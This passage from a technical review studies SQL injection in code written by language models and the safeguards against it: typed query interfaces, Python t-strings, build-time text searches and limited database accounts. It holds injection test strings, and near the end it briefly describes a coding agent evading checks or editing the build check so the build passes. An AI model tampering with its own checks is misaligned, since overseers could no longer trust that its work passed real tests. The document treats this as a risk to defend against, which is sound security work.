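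A specific warning is often enough for a model to repair a flaw. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite Fu, Liang and colleagues' study of Copilot code on GitHub, in which Copilot Chat fixed up to 55.5% of the weaknesses when given the analyser's warnings. They also cite an experiment in which models reduced vulnerabilities by up to 28% by finding and repairing flaws in their own code without such warnings. The two figures come from different programs and models, so comparing them doesn't show how much the warnings helped.

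An analyser that lacks rules for a rare stack won't flag an injectable query, so the model gets no feedback that the query needs changing. The model might also remove the analyser's warnings without making the program safe, for example by moving the unsafe string into a function that the analyser can't trace.

Exploit tests don't need such rules, and combined with a functional test they give the model a clear target. An agent writing the psql script could try different forms of the query, or look up the syntax in the manual, until its script passed both tests. Someone would still have to set up each stack and choose attacks that expose the flaw.

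Patir's team recommend this combination but didn't test it. Their coding agent received no results from the benchmark's attacks, so its high scores aren't evidence that exploit feedback helps.

### What agent tools added

The agent gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini access to files, a command line and a place to run its programs. The model's secure-pass@1 rose from 60.5% to 91.6% on CWEval and from 34.2% to 41.8% on BaxBench, the best result on each benchmark. The tools made the programs both safer and more likely to work, which self-criticism did not.

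Patir and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better software construction, because the tools gave the model no new security knowledge. That explains only part of the CWEval result. The share of programs that worked rose from 84.9% to 96.6%. If the same proportion of working programs had been secure as before, secure-pass@1 would have reached about 69%, not 91.6%. On BaxBench, the same calculation gives 38%, which accounts for about half of the gain.

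Something else must therefore have made the working programs safer, particularly on CWEval. The agent may have taken more time to reason, tested unusual inputs, or followed security advice in its built-in instructions. The comparison changes all of these at once, so we can't tell which mattered. Access to tools alone evidently doesn't guarantee safer code, since the older agent trial in BaxBench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced more working programs but slightly fewer that were also secure.

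The remaining failures also differ between the two benchmarks. On CWEval, the agent left only 6 programs that worked but were insecure and 4 that were broken. On BaxBench, it left 64 insecure programs that worked and 164 broken ones. The agent made a single attempt per task, so these counts are somewhat uncertain, but the difference is too large to be an accident of sampling. Running a program helps an agent find errors that stop the program, but a flaw that lets a visitor read someone else's files may cause no error.

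### What the remedies suggest about the cause

The trials best support the explanation that models leave out defences because nobody asks for them. A general reminder removed more than half of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working but insecure functions, and simple prompts eliminated SQL injection from the mailing-list page for most of the models that Soltanian Fard Jahromi's team tested. SecPI's results refine this explanation, because its models needed to learn to look for weaknesses. Once they had, they could often apply defences in languages that the training hadn't covered.

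Lee and colleagues' results support the explanation about insecure examples, because training on cleaned code sharply reduced SQL injection. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could learn from public code that concatenation is the usual way to write a query and still switch to parameters when the prompt mentions security. This would explain why both reminders and cleaner training data help.

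Two other explanations fit the broken programs seen after self-criticism, named rules and SecPI's training. The safe form may be awkward to write, or the rest of the task may leave the model too little capacity to write it correctly. Agent tools help with either problem because they let the model work in smaller steps and correct its errors. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to check whether the mistakes in the broken programs were in the defence itself or elsewhere.

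These trials provide little evidence about missing joint examples, because all the languages with separate results are common. The most direct test would still be the earlier proposal to compare a reminder with one line of documentation for an unusual driver. A model that failed even with the documentation would need a different remedy, such as training on combining a new notation with a familiar rule.

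## Database interfaces and checks that block the error whoever writes the code

Prompts, training and feedback are meant to make the model write safe queries. A developer can also set up the project so that an injectable query fails to compile, stops the build, or runs with too few permissions to do much harm. These safeguards don't depend on the model's recall, and they work equally well on code that people write.

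Human programmers need these safeguards too. In March 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint alert urging software makers to eliminate SQL injection. They wrote it after attackers exploited the flaw in a file-transfer program, affecting thousands of organisations (CISA, 2024). Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites an estimate by the security company Emsisoft that the attacks on the program, Progress's MOVEit, affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people.

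The alert recommends parameterised queries. Its opening also calls for senior executives to order a formal review of their code and for customers to ask vendors whether they have done one. AHA's *FBI, H-ISAC TLP Clear Secure by Design Alert* (2024) reprints this opening for American hospitals. According to the alert, MySQL introduced prepared statements in 2004, so the defence had been available for two decades when the alert came out.

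The alert's claim that prepared statements eliminate the flaw is too optimistic, because they can't bind column names. Momeni and colleagues found that injection through such names rose from 8.6% of the classifiable public reports on SQL injection in 2022 to 12.7% in 2023. Their counts end before the alert, so they can't show whether it had any effect.

### Queries fixed in the source code

Google's approach is to give queries a type of their own. In its safesql library for Go, the call that runs a query doesn't accept an ordinary string. It accepts only a special query type, which the programmer normally creates from text fixed in the source code:

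```go
good := safesql.New("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?")             // compiles
rows, err := db.Query(good, name)

bad := safesql.New("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'") // compile error
```

This works because the parameter of `New` has a type that only the library can name. Go automatically converts constants to that type, but not string variables, so the concatenated query fails to compile. A coding agent that revises its program until it compiles would therefore have to deal with the problem.

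The same restriction helps with sortable tables. The program can't paste the visitor's chosen column into the query, so it must pick from pieces of SQL that the programmer wrote in advance, which amounts to an allow-list.

Injection is still possible in some cases. Go's standard database package still accepts any string, so the project has to forbid its direct use. The library also needs conversion functions for old code and special cases, which programmers can misuse. A fixed query can also call a stored procedure that builds SQL by concatenation, which the Go compiler can't check.

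Python has a weaker version. Psycopg provides an `SQL` object for fixed pieces of a query and does no escaping on the text inside it. Since version 3.1, its input should be a `LiteralString`, a type for text built only from strings in the source code:

```python
sql.SQL("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = %s")              # correct
sql.SQL("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")  # type error, but it runs
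```

Python ignores such types at runtime, so the protection exists only if the project uses a type checker that supports `LiteralString` and stops the build when the checker reports an error.

### Python's template strings

Python 3.14, released in October 2025, added template strings, or t-strings. They look almost the same as f-strings, the usual way of writing variables directly into text:

```python
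conn.execute(f"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")   # injectable
conn.execute(t"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = {name}")     # Psycopg binds the value
```

An f-string becomes a finished string before the driver receives it, while a t-string becomes a `Template` object that stores the fixed text and the values separately. For the query above, the fixed text is `SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ` and an empty string, with one value between them. The driver can put its own placeholder where the value goes and send the value as data. *PEP 750* (Baker, van Rossum and colleagues, 2024), the proposal that introduced t-strings, gives SQL injection through f-strings as one reason for adding them.

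T-strings suit the habits of programmers and models unusually well because the variable goes directly in the query, where a careless programmer would have put it anyway, and the driver supplies the placeholder syntax.

A driver that doesn't support t-strings will normally stop with an error, which is inconvenient but safe. The error occurs because a `Template` isn't a string and Python doesn't automatically convert it into a finished query.

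Two major Python libraries supported t-strings by October 2026. Psycopg (2025) announced support in version 3.3, and SQLAlchemy's *2.1 Changelog* (2026) lists a new `tstring()` function in the version released that September. Other projects were still discussing support. In the Django forum thread *Supporting t-strings from Python 3.14*, a contributor proposed accepting them in Django's raw-query calls. In *Feature request*, cgranade asked for t-string support in APSW, a driver for SQLite, and included a short function that converts a t-string into a query and its values.

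Separate libraries do this conversion for drivers that lack support. The catalogue *awesome t strings* lists several, including t-sql, which can produce all five placeholder styles in Python's database specification. This could help with an uncommon Python driver, because the model could write the same query as for any other. SQL-tString, which pgjones describes in *Show HN*, also handles column names. It raises an error if a query uses a variable as a column name, unless the programmer has declared which values are valid.

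Little information is available on how widely t-strings are used. SQLAlchemy's *News and Updates* (2026) mentions "many more environments upgrading" to version 2.1 in October 2026, but that doesn't show how many of those environments use t-strings. The feature was also still changing. Version 2.1.2, released eight days after 2.1.0, stopped `tstring()` from treating a colon in the fixed text as the start of a parameter.

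Models may also be slow to use t-strings, since older public code contains none. The safe call is short but examples are rare, so t-strings are a convenient real substitute for the invented `@@` placeholder proposed earlier. None of the experiments described so far tested models with t-strings.

### What can still get through a template

Psycopg's `execute` also accepts ordinary strings, so a model that writes `f` instead of `t` and adds quotation marks still produces a query that runs but is open to injection. SQLAlchemy's tests check that `tstring()` raises an error when it receives an ordinary string, but the older `text()` function still accepts one.

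Column names need special treatment. Psycopg's *Template string queries* describes an `:i` option that quotes a value as an identifier and a `:q` option that inserts another template as part of the query. A sortable table could use both:

```python
direction = t"DESC" if descending else t"ASC"
conn.execute(t"SELECT name FROM users ORDER BY {column:i} {direction:q}")
```

A visitor can't inject SQL here, but can still choose any column, including `password_hash`. Even the order of the results might then reveal something about the hidden values. The program also needs an allow-list for `column`.

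The riskiest gap is a plausible repair. Python refuses to join a template and an ordinary string, because it can't tell whether the string is fixed text or a value. A programmer can resolve this by wrapping the string in `Template`, which declares it to be fixed text:

```python
t"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + t"'"            # error
t"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + Template(name) + t"'"  # injectable
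```

Baker and colleagues show this use of `Template` next to the alternative that keeps the string as a value. An agent trying to remove the error could choose either, and both might pass an ordinary test. A project that uses t-strings should therefore flag every call to `Template` for review.

### Checks on the finished program

A check in the build can catch what the interface allows. Its usefulness for an unusual stack depends mainly on how much the tool has to know about that stack:

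| Measure | What it needs | Bash with psql |
|---|---|---|
| Taint analysis | A parser and a list of sinks | Probably no suitable rules |
| Text search for query calls | The names of the calls | Works |
| Injection tests | A running copy and a list of inputs | Work |
| Review of raw queries | A reviewer who knows the notation | Works if the reviewer can tell `:name` from `:'name'` |
| Limited database account | A database with separate accounts | Works |

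Analysers can lag behind new features even in a popular language. CodeQL couldn't parse Python's t-strings until January 2026, when its maintainers merged a change proposed the previous October in *Python* (tausbn, 2025). Besides parsing t-strings, an analyser needs rules for the functions that accept them.

A text search stops the build if a query call appears outside an approved file. It is cruder than taint analysis but much easier to apply to Bash or R. It also leaves reviewers with a short list of places where SQL can run, so they can read every raw query without searching for it first.

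Checks need to be compulsory, because a scan that a hurried team can skip is weaker than one that blocks the release. *Secure coding for web applications* (Kiashemshaki, Jalili Torkamani and Mahmoudi, 2025) cites a survey by the security company Contrast Security in which 53% of organisations admitted skipping security scans to release software sooner. The paper gives the same percentage for developers who have never had training in secure coding, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

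To test a search by name for injection, a tester can first send `O'Reilly`, which should find the customer of that name without a database error. The tester can then send `alice' AND '1'='1`. If the program binds the value, it finds nobody, but if it pastes the value into the query, it finds Alice. The tester should repeat this for every form field, cookie and part of the URL that reaches a query, changing the test values where the query expects a number or column name.

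Momeni and colleagues mention second-order injection, a two-step attack in which a program stores a malicious value safely but later pastes it into another query. To catch this, the tester has to save malicious text, then open the reports and administration pages that use it.

A limited database account reduces the harm when the other checks fail. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could create an account for the search page like this:

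```sql
CREATE ROLE search_page LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, name) ON users TO search_page;
```

If the earlier Bash script used this account, the attack that tried to empty the `users` table would fail with a permission error. An attacker couldn't read or sort by `password_hash` either. But `' OR '1'='1` would still return every user's number, because the page has permission to read those. Limited accounts therefore reduce the damage from an injection but don't prevent it. SQLite has no user accounts, though a page that only reads data can open the database file in read-only mode.

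### A procedure for an unusual stack

A developer using a stack such as Bash with psql can combine these measures without waiting for a tool maker to support that stack. This takes some work at the start, but most of it is needed only once per project.

The first step, before asking the model for code, is to find the call that passes a value separately from the SQL or quotes it correctly, and to test it with `O'Reilly`. In R, this is the `params` argument of `dbGetQuery`. In a Bash script, it is `:'name'` in text that psql reads from a file or a here-document. If the stack has no such call, it is probably better to put the queries in a small service written in a language that has one.

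Then wrap the call in a helper. This one keeps the SQL in separate files, so the web scripts never handle it:

```bash
# lib/db.sh    usage: run_query find_user.sql name="$name"
run_query() {
    local file=$1 args=() pair
    shift
    for pair in "$@"; do args+=(-v "$pair"); done
    psql -X -d shop -At -v ON_ERROR_STOP=1 "${args[@]}" -f "/srv/shop/queries/$file"
}
```

The file `find_user.sql` contains one line:

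```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = :'name';
```

This gives Bash something close to Google's query types, because the query is fixed before the visitor's text arrives. A participant in *Using python 3.14 template strings*, another discussion about APSW, prefers to do the same in Python, with named queries in a separate text file.

Putting the helper, one query file and one example call in the model's context should help, because Copilot imitated a neighbouring database function whether it was safe or unsafe. The example also shows the notation, so the model doesn't have to work out psql's quoting rules.

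Next, forbid the other ways of making a query. If the web scripts are in a folder called `cgi-bin`, two searches cover the obvious mistakes:

```bash
! grep -rnw psql cgi-bin &&
! grep -nE '(^|[^:]):[A-Za-z_]' queries/*.sql
```

The build should stop unless this command succeeds. It searches for calls to psql outside the helper and for psql variables without quotation marks, such as `:name`. Some harmless text will trigger false alarms, but in a small project these are a minor problem. The error message should name the helper so that an agent can use it instead.

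For a sortable table, the Bash script should also check the visitor's chosen sort column against an allow-list before psql quotes it as an identifier with `:"column"`.

As a final check, developers can attempt SQL injection through every input on a running copy of the site that uses the same limited database account as the live site. They can keep these attacks as automatic tests and add one whenever the model adds an input. To confirm that the tests work, they can rewrite one query to concatenate its input into the SQL and check that the tests fail.

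### If the model goes round the interface

A model can ignore the helper, call another database client, or write a new adapter that has the original flaw. People do this as well. In the APSW discussion, one user's adapter for t-strings initially bound every value, so using it for a table name produced an error. The user then suggested a `:sql` option to solve that problem:

```python
conn.execute(t'select * from {table:sql}')
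```

The option pastes the value into the query unchanged, so it provides no protection if a visitor can influence `table`. It looks much like Psycopg's `:i`, and a model that has learned the notation from one library could easily misuse it in the other.

Text searches catch accidental bypasses, such as a forgotten call to psql, but can miss deliberate ones. A script can evade the search by building the command's name from two pieces or by starting a Python program that opens its own database connection. An agent with access to the whole project might also change the check to make the build pass. The developer should keep the helper and the checks where the agent can't edit them, run the checks on a separate system, and require a person to approve any new database client.

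Database permissions are harder to bypass, because the server enforces them whatever language the program uses. An administrator can remove the web account's access to the tables and let it call only a few stored functions, such as `find_user`. If a model then writes its own query on the `users` table, the query fails with a permission error during normal testing, so there is much less reason to take that shortcut.

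Limiting the account to functions the administrator has exposed doesn't remove injection completely. A script could still paste a visitor's text into the call to `find_user`, and an attacker could use that to call any other function the account is allowed to run. But as long as the functions themselves don't build SQL by concatenation, the attacker is confined to the exposed operations, a much smaller set than everything SQL can do.

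Library bugs are another limit. SQLAlchemy 2.1.7 fixed a bug that let some options for linking tables insert arbitrary text into the commands it generates for creating tables. Few websites let visitors choose these options, so the practical risk was probably small. But a query can be unsafe even when the model uses the approved interface as intended, so the injection tests and limited accounts are still useful after adopting one.
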